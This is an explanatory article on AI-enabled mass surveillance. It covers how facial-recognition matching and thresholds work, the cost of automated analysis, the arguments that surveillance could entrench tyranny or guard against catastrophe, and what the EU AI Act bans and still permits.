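# AI-enabled mass surveillance as a catastrophic risk and as a security tool

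## What is AI-enabled mass surveillance?

AI-enabled mass surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to monitor a whole population, or everyone in a particular place, rather than named suspects. Facial recognition on street cameras is the best-known form, but the term also covers software that reads social media posts in bulk, tracks number plates across a city or rates people by their records. The European Union bans some uses, but China and many other states run similar systems as ordinary public-security infrastructure, and several democracies are expanding theirs.

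Some people reserve the term for more complete surveillance. In 2026 several employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance. The brief, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *i want the deal that the us government got*, describes a capacity to monitor everyone's behaviour continuously, interpret it and respond in real time. Most systems in use today do much less, and much of the debate is about whether they are steps towards that capacity.

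### Who is monitored, and when

Mass surveillance monitors a place or a population to find people of interest. In targeted surveillance, by contrast, investigators watch a particular person they already have reason to suspect.

Live facial recognition has features of both. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) stresses that officers are looking only for people on a specific list, and that the software immediately deletes everyone else's biometric data. The United Nations human rights office objected in a 2022 report on privacy that such cameras must process the face of every person who passes, which makes the intrusion indiscriminate. Both descriptions are accurate, but the practice still counts as mass surveillance in the sense given above, because finding the people on the list requires scanning everybody. Quick deletion makes the scan less intrusive but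 does not change whom it covers, and a later government could drop the deletion rule while keeping the same cameras.

Facial recognition also has two different uses. Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares its user's face with one stored image or an airport gate compares a traveller's face with one passport photo. Identification tries to establish who a person is by comparing their face with many stored faces. When this is done from a distance and without the person taking part, it is usually called remote biometric identification, and this is the form that worries critics. A person unlocking a phone knows about the comparison and has chosen it, which is seldom true of someone crossing a station concourse.

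Real-time (or "live") identification matches people as they pass a camera, so that officers can stop them on the spot, while retrospective identification searches footage afterwards. All 43 police forces in England and Wales run retrospective searches, whereas 13 had live systems in March 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Police forces and other agencies make around 25,000 retrospective searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search software.

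The United Nations office judged that retrospective searching can be just as intrusive as live searching unless police use it with great restraint. It can draw on phones, doorbells and social media as well as police cameras, and it can cover events that nobody was monitoring at the time, such as a demonstration. It is probably less intrusive than live searching when police are looking for one suspect in one robbery.

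### How a face-matching system works

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a trial on the railways, has an authorising officer approve the operation and a watchlist before the cameras go on. The watchlist is a set of faces of wanted or monitored people, which the software compares with the faces of passers-by.

A camera then films a defined area. Current systems typically need between 20 and 100 pixels between a person's eyes, and an ordinary two-megapixel camera can cover three or four people walking side by side. Harsh sunlight, a lowered head or a dense crowd makes the result worse. Software detects each face and converts it into a template, a string of numbers that represents the face's features. Templates are specific to the algorithm that made them, so a police force that changes supplier has to regenerate its whole watchlist from the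 original photographs.

The software then compares the passer-by's template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score, commonly between 0 and 1. If the highest score reaches the threshold the operators have chosen, the system sends an alert. The alert shows the two pictures side by side on an officer's screen, and the officer decides whether they are of the same person and whether to approach.

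An alert is therefore a suggestion, and even a correct one may not lead to an arrest. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment in Victoria, central London, where the system flagged a man within the first hour. Officers questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later said the alert was about court-imposed restrictions on him, not a warrant.

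The protection a human check gives depends on how seriously people take it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used by authorities in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. One feature it lists as making authoritarian practices easier is that users did not follow the oversight procedures, so the check existed formally but not in practice.

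### The threshold

The threshold *t* affects which errors the system makes. Two photographs of one person can differ a good deal in light, angle and age, while two strangers can look alike, so the scores of true pairs and false pairs overlap and no threshold separates them perfectly. Raising *t* reduces false alerts, where the system reports a match for someone who is not the person on the watchlist, but increases missed matches, where a listed person walks past and the system does not alert. Lowering *t* does the reverse.

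Police measure the two errors separately. The true recognition rate is the share of passes by listed people that produce a correct alert. If ten listed people each walk by once and the system flags nine, the rate is 90%. The false alert rate is the number of unlisted people flagged, divided by everyone who passes, so even a tiny rate can mean many mistaken alerts in a large enough crowd. Police cannot measure the true recognition rate during ordinary operations, because nobody knows how many listed people went by unnoticed. To measure it, British Transport Police put staff volunteers on a test list and have them walk past the cameras.

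A longer watchlist also makes false matches more likely. If each comparison has a small chance *f* of a false match, a passer-by compared against a list of *N* people has a roughly *N* × *f* chance of being falsely matched. This is one reason for the rule in the railway policy that officers must keep lists as short as the operation allows.

In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition software used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At the forces' chosen setting, the software had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the list, its chance of wrongly flagging someone who wasn't on it was at most 1 in 6,000. Some British live systems use a match threshold of 0.6. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found more false matches at 0.58 and 0.56, with a statistically significant excess among Black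 people. A change of a few hundredths, which passers-by cannot see, can therefore determine whether errors fall evenly across racial groups.

Institutional pressure also affects the choice of threshold, as happened in a British dispute over retrospective searching. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the national search software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. They ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned any possible match from 56% to 14%. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reports, citing internal documents, that forces complained about the loss of leads and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. The figures don't show how many of the lost leads were good. A search that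 returns only strangers also counts as returning a "possible match", so investigations could have lost far fewer useful leads than the drop suggests.

### Joining, predicting and scoring

Data fusion means joining camera, phone, travel, purchase and identity records into one profile of a person. Software matches a person's records across separate databases using a shared key, such as a face, number plate, phone number or identity-card number. Joining a camera record of someone on a street at 6 p.m. to phone and payment records can show whom they met there and how often they go. The United Nations office reported that authorities increasingly merge facial-recognition feeds with social media data and government files on migration, social security and arrests, in some cases including lists of people flagged for political reasons. Governments can also buy data from commercial brokers, which lets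 them get around limits on what they may collect themselves.

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime or unrest will occur, or who will be involved. It can produce maps of likely hotspots, which guide patrols, or risk scores for named individuals, where errors have much heavier consequences for the person affected. Both kinds of forecast are based on past records, which partly reflect where police were already looking, so heavy patrols in a neighbourhood can generate data used to justify more. The same methods can be used to predict protests, and Sania and colleagues warn that vague definitions of suspicion let a government act against opponents before they organise.

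Social scoring is rating people on their behaviour or traits in a way that leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or unrelated to what was rated. A city would be doing this if it refused someone a school place because of their online posts, but a lender that turned down an applicant with unpaid loans would not, because the record is relevant to the decision. European Union law bans the practice. It is disputed how much of China's social credit system fits the definition. People often give it as the standard example, but it is mostly a collection of blacklists, company records and local schemes for enforcing legal and financial duties.

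### What AI changes

Recording was cheap long before modern AI, but watching the recordings was expensive. The United States had about 70 million surveillance cameras in 2018, and industry forecasts put the world total above one billion in 2021. The NZ Herald reported that the US Justice Department once described monitoring such footage as "boring and mesmerising", with attention fading after about 20 minutes. Most video therefore went unseen unless an incident made it worth searching. Similarly, a state could store millions of messages but needed people to read them. The main change AI brings is to remove this shortage of people to watch and read, which had unintentionally protected privacy.

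By 2022, according to the United Nations office, small teams with analytical software could already profile thousands of social media accounts. But older video software recognised only the objects that developers had laboriously trained it on. Vision-language models, which combine image recognition with the general knowledge of a language model, are much more flexible. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) explains that such a model might identify a zebra even if its training data included no pictures of zebras, because it has learned from text that a zebra resembles a striped horse. An operator can type a request in plain English, such as one for an alert whenever a Black man enters a neighbourhood.

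Stanley put the price of such analysis at roughly 10 cents per hour of video, which is 150 times cheaper than paying a guard, say, $15 an hour to watch one screen. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimated that processing one frame every ten seconds from 100 million American cameras would cost $30 billion a year, and expected the price of a given level of AI capability to keep falling about tenfold annually. His estimate holds up reasonably well. It implies about a hundredth of a cent per frame, while a calculation that Stanley cites, for 68,000 photographs costing $1.68 in total, implies a quarter of that. Analyzing continuous video from the same cameras at Stanley's rate would cost nearly $90 billion a year. These figures leave out the cost of connecting cameras that belong to millions of separate owners, which could well be harder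 than analyzing the video.

Stanley also reported that these models miscounted objects, misjudged their relative positions and sometimes described things that were not there. Models have improved since early 2025, but software can still do damage if it is right often enough that people stop checking it. Enforcement can also require many people even when surveillance is automated. Somebody has to respond to each alert, and the British railway policy warns that too large a watchlist will overwhelm the available officers. Penalties applied through databases, such as a blocked ticket purchase or a frozen account, need far fewer people.

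AI may also reduce the expertise needed to build surveillance systems. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) reported that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 direct surveillance-related requests (60%). It gave the most help with infrastructure and with designs that combined several techniques, and less with disinformation and fully automated monitoring.

The 60% figure applies only to Hussain's list of requests, which was not a representative sample and included some that resembled ordinary engineering questions. Hussain tested one chatbot between March and May 2026, ran each request once in its basic form and graded the answers alone, though two AI graders mostly agreed. OpenAI did not disclose the model version. More importantly, the study did not compare the answers with the results of an ordinary web search, so it cannot show how much they added to what was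 already public. Hussain acknowledges that a skilled engineer would probably manage without the help, and expects the gain to go to less skilled people and to states with little technical capacity. In at least one real case, accounts that OpenAI linked to China used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring protests on social media. OpenAI banned them in February 2025.

### Three ways of framing it

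In the public-security framing, surveillance is ordinary infrastructure for preventing crime, terrorism and disorder. The British government's guide, for example, opens with examples of police using facial recognition to find a jewellery thief, a missing teenager and a sexual predator. On this view, the important questions are whether the system works, what it costs and how often it makes mistakes.

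Under the rights framing, surveillance interferes with privacy and other freedoms, and the state must either justify it or stop. The United Nations office asks whether a measure has a basis in law, is necessary for a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. Critics of the London deployments say that scanning every passer-by undermines the presumption of innocence. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, goes further and supports a complete ban on government use of face recognition.

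The catastrophic-risk framing concerns harm to a whole society, mainly a lasting loss of political freedom. The concern is that a government able to find and stop opposition early and at little cost will become entrenched, meaning much harder to remove or reform. Searches that are each lawful and accurate can still add to this danger if they help build a capacity that a later government could use against its opponents.

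People can hold more than one of these views, but the same fact may count differently in each. Better accuracy clearly helps public security. It answers one rights objection, about mistaken stops and unequal error rates, but not the objection to being scanned at all. It may make entrenchment more of a concern, since a government trying to find its critics would also want a system that rarely makes mistakes.

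## Why do some people call it a catastrophic risk?

The case for calling mass surveillance a catastrophic risk is an argument about how tyrannies end. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but even the most successful rarely survived more than a few decades, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*, from a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling large-scale problems. Some researchers think AI could remove the things that brought those governments down. Their argument has five steps:

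1. Past tyrannies depended on large numbers of informants, police and officials.
2. AI can do much of that work instead.
3. A government that detects dissent early and needs few willing helpers is very hard to overthrow.
4. If no free country survives to compete with it, its rule could last indefinitely.
5. A permanent loss of freedom would be comparable to other global catastrophes, such as a nuclear war.

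The steps come from different authors. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about lasting tyranny in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The philosopher Toby Ord explained why such tyranny might rank with human extinction, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, added the claim that AI can replace the people a dictator needs. They don't agree on everything. Caplan, for example, thought better surveillance would make little difference.

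### The need for helpers

In East Germany, about one citizen in a hundred was an informant for the secret police. Someone had to recruit the informants, read their reports and decide whom to arrest, and anyone involved could lie, stall or change sides. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane humans are willing to be.

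History only partly supports this. The Nazi, Soviet and Maoist governments found enough willing helpers to kill on an enormous scale. Caplan points out that later Soviet leaders kept the country in fear by jailing just a few thousand dissidents a year. Helpers' reluctance seems to matter most in a crisis, when a government needs them to attack a crowd. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the hardliners' coup collapsed within days.

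AI already does much of the work of surveillance. Amodei describes a future "powerful AI", equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought might be only one or two years away. He thinks it could probably break into any computer, make sense of all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

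A government that uses surveillance to list its opponents still needs a way to arrest them. Replacing soldiers and riot police would take fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei acknowledges that most of the drones in use in Ukraine are not fully autonomous. He treats surveillance as one of four tools, alongside autonomous weapons, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy. Surveillance alone replaces informants but not soldiers, so his full argument is about all four tools together. Someone could accept it and still think that a city's face-matching cameras, with no automated force behind them, pose a much smaller danger.

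A government that automates repression comes to depend on engineers, datacentre operators and chip suppliers. There are far fewer of them than there are informants in a network, so they are easier to pay well and to watch, but a handful of them could do more damage by walking out. In *Extreme power concentration*, also written for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that AI could reduce the value of human labour and give small groups large AI workforces. If that happened, a general strike would be much less effective, and rulers would have less reason to keep the population content.

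### Would it keep a government in power?

Caplan's history of totalitarianism counts against the view that surveillance is the key to staying in power. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Hitler faced no serious internal opposition before that. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Their systems were most secure when millions were starving, and reform came later, in comparatively good times, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms.

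Caplan thinks the real danger to such a system is a secret sceptic who rises through the ruling party. Better surveillance would help root out ordinary dissent but do little to expose this person, so he argues that it "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". East Germany fits his account. Its informants were still working in 1989, but they could not save the government once Moscow stopped supporting it.

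80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists improved surveillance among the developments that, "according to Caplan", could make totalitarianism far more stable, but Caplan wrote nearly the opposite. The technologies that worried him were brain scans, drugs that make people docile, genetic selection for obedience and longer lives for dictators.

His objection may no longer hold, because surveillance can do more than it could when he made it. Caplan summarised the chapter on the economics blog Econlib (2005), years before modern AI, and he was thinking of the telescreen in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a television that watches its viewers. But he did fear anything that could reveal what officials were thinking, because a party could then screen out sceptics before promoting them. Amodei's imagined system, which infers disagreement from billions of conversations, is closer to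 Caplan's brain scan than to the telescreen, so by Caplan's own reasoning it would be dangerous if it worked.

AI surveillance might not work, because frightened people hide their views. When everyone praises the leader, the leader can't tell from praise who is loyal, and software trained on what people say has few honest examples to learn from. Even very accurate software could flag mostly the wrong people, because so few people are organising against the government. Suppose that 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are doing so, and that a system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,900 organisers and about a million others, so only about one in a hundred of the people flagged would be an organiser.

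A dictator might not mind if surveillance software wrongly flagged a million people. Blocking them from trains or government jobs takes little effort if a database does the work, and fear may spread further when the choice of victims looks arbitrary. But if loyal people suffer as often as disloyal ones, loyalty no longer protects them and people have less reason to conform. The software would be more useful against insiders. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 5,000 senior officials, investigators could question those 50 people one by one.

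Insiders are also the people best placed to overthrow a ruler, and AI surveillance could help them as well as the ruler. Whoever runs the system can read the leader's messages or leave a fellow conspirator's name off a list of suspects. But a palace coup may change little for most citizens. The Communists who removed Khrushchev in 1964 did not bring back mass murder, but they shut down public discussion of the party's crimes. A regime can stay entrenched while its leaders change, and it becomes more entrenched if each group of plotters inherits the surveillance system.

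AI surveillance would probably make popular uprisings harder to start. It is much less clear that it would stop a ruling party from losing faith in itself, which is what ended Soviet rule. Studies of unrest and repression can test the effect over a few years, but nobody has data on whether a government can use AI to keep choosing its successors well for a century.

### When free rivals remain

Free countries weakened totalitarian ones partly by being visibly richer and happier. Party elites travelled more than ordinary citizens and were demoralised by the difference they saw. Caplan thinks this was probably the main reason new leaders moderated their policies. A government could prevent this by shutting out the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but a closed country has trouble borrowing ideas and falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be able to remove its government at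 little risk to themselves.

A totalitarian world government would escape this choice because it would have no other country to be compared with or to fall behind. A few totalitarian powers that divided the world among themselves, as in Orwell's novel, would also escape it, though to a lesser degree. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country was left.

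Caplan calls these figures guesses, but they imply that he put the chance of a single world state at no more than about one in five, and that nearly all of his concern came from that possibility. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than 5%, arguing that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not last for ever. This is partly a disagreement about definitions, because Caplan's figure was for a thousand years, not for ever.

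Amodei worries about rivals for two other reasons. One is that the leading country could use its AI to build better AI, extend its lead and then dominate everyone else. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War marines. Bostrom had raised a similar possibility with Caplan, who answered in a footnote that modern communications would stop any country from monopolising a breakthrough for long enough to dominate the others. Caplan's answer looks reasonable for a single invention, since rivals can copy it, but weaker for a lead that keeps growing. However, Amodei ranked China second only to the United States, and neither of two close competitors is near a monopoly.

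His other reason is that rivals may not help the people inside a repressive state. Even if several powers held each other in check, each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with. North Korea gives this some support. It has lasted since 1948, mostly without AI, through two father-to-son successions and with a rich democracy on its southern border. A lasting local tyranny evidently doesn't require the defeat of every free country, so the fourth step is needed only for the claim that the whole world could be trapped.

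### How bad it would be

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes three kinds of existential catastrophe, all of which permanently destroy humanity's potential. They are extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value. Ord also divides dystopias by whether the people living in them want them. Nobody may want the result, for example when each person acts sensibly but everyone ends up worse off. Most people may want it and be mistaken about its value. In an enforced dystopia, the kind relevant to surveillance, a minority imposes it on everyone else.

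Ord thinks AI could make such a regime far more stable than those of Hitler and Stalin by monitoring in detail everything that happens in public places, on the street and online. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he notes that the internet and encrypted messages also give people new tools for rebellion, and that the balance may hold or even shift towards freedom. He claims only "a credible chance" that it will shift towards control.

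Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if entering it closes off almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, though it doesn't have to last for millions of years. If those chances remain once the regime ends, he calls the period a dark age. Three centuries of worldwide tyranny followed by recovery would be a dark age, however terrible for the people who lived through it.

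Caplan thought that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, even though totalitarian states leave most of their people alive. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge had the highest death rate of any totalitarian state, and 75% of its people were still alive after three years. He also argued that totalitarianism does indirect harm, because subordinates are afraid to report bad news and their leaders therefore fail to see other disasters coming. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

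Caplan and Ord describe totalitarianism, which tries to remake people and control nearly every part of life. Most governments that use mass surveillance are not attempting that, a difference often missed in this argument. Caplan distinguished totalitarian states from authoritarian ones, which have historically been durable and many of which provide reasonable prosperity and happiness. An authoritarian surveillance state could deny people any say in government for generations without making their lives worthless. Such a lasting loss of political freedom across a whole society would be a catastrophe in one sense, but it would probably not meet Ord's test. The claim that surveillance could cause this loss needs different evidence from the claim that it could meet Ord's test, and is much easier to defend.

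### Surveillance as protection against catastrophe

Concern about catastrophes can also be a reason to want more surveillance. The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

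Bostrom's main example is an imaginary past in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method, and nobody could confiscate all the glass and metal. A few people among billions would be willing to destroy cities, and no ordinary police force could stop them all. According to Bostrom, we were lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, and engineered diseases may turn out to be easier.

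Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have a limited capacity to watch people and stop them before they act, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to cause destruction even if it would badly harm them too. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

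Bostrom concludes that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" for general protection against dangers of this type. In some scenarios it would have to be in place before anyone invented the dangerous technology. He does not say that the world should build it now. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he says that any policy decision would have to take other strong considerations into account.

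If Bostrom is right, refusing mass surveillance could itself lead to catastrophe. This is a serious problem for the permanent-tyranny argument, though it doesn't refute it. Surveillance would be worth having if it were expected to prevent more harm than it would cause through lasting tyranny. Nobody has good estimates of either harm, and 80,000 Hours, which takes both dangers seriously, says it is unsure which is larger.

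The proposed protection also requires the conditions that Caplan feared. A state able to stop any small group from building a bomb could also stop any small group from organising an opposition party, since both begin with a few people talking in private. Bostrom's general solution would also strengthen global governance, which could remove the outside competition that Caplan relied on to wear tyrannies down. Caplan had already warned in 2008 that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the justification for a world government that then turned totalitarian. As a partial safeguard, *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, calls on scholars in the field to state their moral and factual assumptions openly and to make the field's judgements more democratic.

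Narrower measures would avoid much of this conflict. Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Amodei, who also fears engineered diseases, wants AI companies to block dangerous requests and the law to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. While such an obvious gap remains open, it is hard to argue that the next step must be to watch everyone. Bostrom would answer, correctly, that narrow measures protect only against dangers somebody has already thought of.

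### Who uses this language

Few people have worked on the argument in depth, and many of them know one another. Ord worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. Amodei thanks Allan Dafoe, a researcher who listed "robust totalitarianism" among four sources of catastrophic risk from AI, for comments on both essays. Much of this work comes from the effective altruism movement. Agreement among these writers is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately. According to the EA Forum, a website of the movement, the literature on the subject is very small, no detailed analysis exists of how AI would affect the risk, and AI could also destabilise totalitarian governments.

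No government appears to have adopted the position that mass surveillance is a catastrophic risk. Governments mostly treat it as a matter of public security or rights, though they do use the word "catastrophic" for other dangers from AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union warned of possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. They singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and mentioned privacy separately as something to protect.

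Perhaps the closest to an exception is a 2017 report that two research groups produced with Finland's foreign ministry. It said that a long future under a brutal global totalitarian state "could arguably be worse than complete extinction". The passage was about totalitarianism in general, and its wording reads like the researchers' own. The difference in language is not surprising, because a court can decide whether a particular camera scheme is necessary and proportionate but would struggle to rule on whether it contributes to tyranny decades from now. Governments that run such systems also have an obvious reason not to call them a threat to humanity.

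People in AI companies, above all Amodei, use the strongest public language about this risk. He calls domestic mass surveillance a bright red line for democracies, and in the later essay he writes of "potentially permanent" repression. He thinks existing law leaves gaps. He argues that the US government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the constitution, and that AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He also wants to stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies.

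Amodei's best-known proposal is that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should "in some cases" count as a crime against humanity. He was not referring to today's street cameras. His proposal would change the law. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, counts murder, enslavement, persecution and similar acts as crimes against humanity when they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. It doesn't list surveillance, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the surveillance was a means of persecution.

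*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) judged Amodei's January essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Other commentators distrusted his motives. Quartz described the warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

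Amodei's conflict of interest is a better reason to doubt the policies he proposes than to dismiss the danger. Strict rules could be easier for a large company to meet than for a small one, and limits on chip sales to China hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors. But Caplan and Ord made the central argument years earlier, and neither had an AI company to protect. Amodei also names AI companies as a possible source of tyranny, and Anthropic put government business at risk by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance.

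Amodei's remedies also strengthen the criticism that his version serves American rivalry with China. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among his concerns, wants to deny it advanced chips and supports using AI to help democracies' intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official could fairly read this as a plan to weaken the government, which would be a reason to tighten surveillance. Amodei also asks democracies to accept limits, since members of his proposed coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which partly answers Caplan's fear of political union, but all would still depend on a shared supply of chips that chip-making countries could cut off.

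## What does European Union law ban, and what does it still allow?

The European Union bans several kinds of AI surveillance and allows many others under conditions. The bans are in Article 5 of the AI Act, passed in 2024, and have applied since 2 February 2025. In keeping with the rights framing, EU lawmakers prohibited these practices because they violate dignity, privacy, equality and other rights, not because they might make a tyranny permanent. But one reason they gave for restricting live facial recognition, that people who feel constantly watched may be less willing to protest, bears on both concerns.

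The main guide to Article 5 is the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), written by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission approved the content in February 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines in July, and versions in all EU languages date from 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively interpret the Act, so a national court could decide one of the Commission's examples differently.

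Regulators can fine a company that breaks one of the bans up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether and how much its regulators may fine public authorities, so a police force that breaks the law may face no fine.

### Social scoring

The social scoring ban covers private companies as well as governments. Under the wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, it applies only if all of these conditions are met:

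1. Someone supplies an AI system in the EU or uses one there.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people, or groups of people, over a certain period of time.
3. It does so using their social behaviour or their personal or personality characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted.
4. The resulting score leads to worse treatment for some of them.
5. The worse treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

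Most disputes will probably be about the fifth condition. Suppose a benefits office scores claimants for possible fraud. If the score uses only their past claims, and a high score leads a caseworker to check some documents, the ban probably doesn't apply. Recital 31, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, protects lawful evaluation carried out for a specific purpose. If the office added data on claimants' friends and online posts, and stopped payments to anyone with a high score, it would be using information from one part of life to punish people in another. That would probably be illegal even if the score predicted fraud well.

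The wording could apply to a European insurer or landlord as well as to a state scheme such as China's social credit system.

### Four narrower bans

The Act also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. This stops a company from collecting billions of online photographs for police to search, but the ban doesn't cover police searches of photographs that the state already holds.

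The law bans using software to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The word "solely" narrows this ban considerably. Police can still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Commission also treats forecasts about places, such as maps of likely crime hotspots, as generally outside the ban.

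Biometric categorisation means sorting people by their faces or other bodily data. The Act bans it when the aim is to work out someone's race, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexuality, sex life or union membership. Police may still label and filter image collections they obtained lawfully. The restriction to biometric data matters for the permanent-tyranny argument because Amodei mainly fears software that works out people's loyalties from what they say and write. This ban would not cover such software, because the content of a message is not biometric data. The social scoring ban might, but only once the state began treating people worse because of the results.

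The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A police force that used software to look for anger in a crowd would not break this ban, but it would have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are permitted if they meet requirements such as testing and human oversight.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without loosening any of the surveillance bans. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions, on AI that generates intimate images of real people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

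Another change to the Act affects surveillance more. The EU postponed one large group of high-risk obligations by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments. The group includes the rules for the types of remote biometric identification that the Act does not ban.

### Live identification by police

The ban on real-time remote biometric identification is the part of Article 5 that most directly concerns street cameras. The European Commission breaks it down into five conditions, all of which must be met:

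1. The system carries out remote biometric identification.
2. Someone is using it, as opposed to making or selling it.
3. The identification happens in real time.
4. It happens in a publicly accessible space.
5. The purpose is law enforcement.

Identification by cameras on the ceiling of a metro station is remote, even if there is a sign about them, but identification at a ticket gate that passengers deliberately approach to have their faces read is not. Systems that recognise people by their voice or walk can also count as remote, as can software that follows a suspect from place to place.

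The Act doesn't define "real time" in seconds or minutes. The term covers searches made after a short delay, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a moment before searching. The Commission considers a search to be outside the ban at least when the delay is long enough that the person has probably left the place. Software that checks everyone entering a concert is therefore working in real time. If police film the entrance and search the recording after the concert for someone who committed an assault there, the identification is retrospective.

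Publicly accessible spaces include shops, stadiums, stations, doctors' surgeries and ticketed concerts, whoever owns them. They do not include prisons, border crossing points, websites or workplaces that staff enter with a badge. An airport terminal is publicly accessible except for its passport control area.

Law enforcement covers preventing crime as well as investigating it, and it includes work that a transport company or sports federation does under police instructions. Police therefore may not scan a street to identify a shoplifter. The ban does not cover a business acting on its own behalf, such as a supermarket that scans its customers for known shoplifters, but the supermarket still has to comply with EU data protection law, which may well forbid the practice.

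Ireland and Denmark have treaty opt-outs from parts of EU policing law and may choose not to apply this ban in full.

### When police may scan live

Live identification by police is illegal throughout the EU unless a country passes a law to permit it. That law can allow it for up to three purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and finding missing people;
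- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- finding or identifying a person suspected or convicted of a serious crime.

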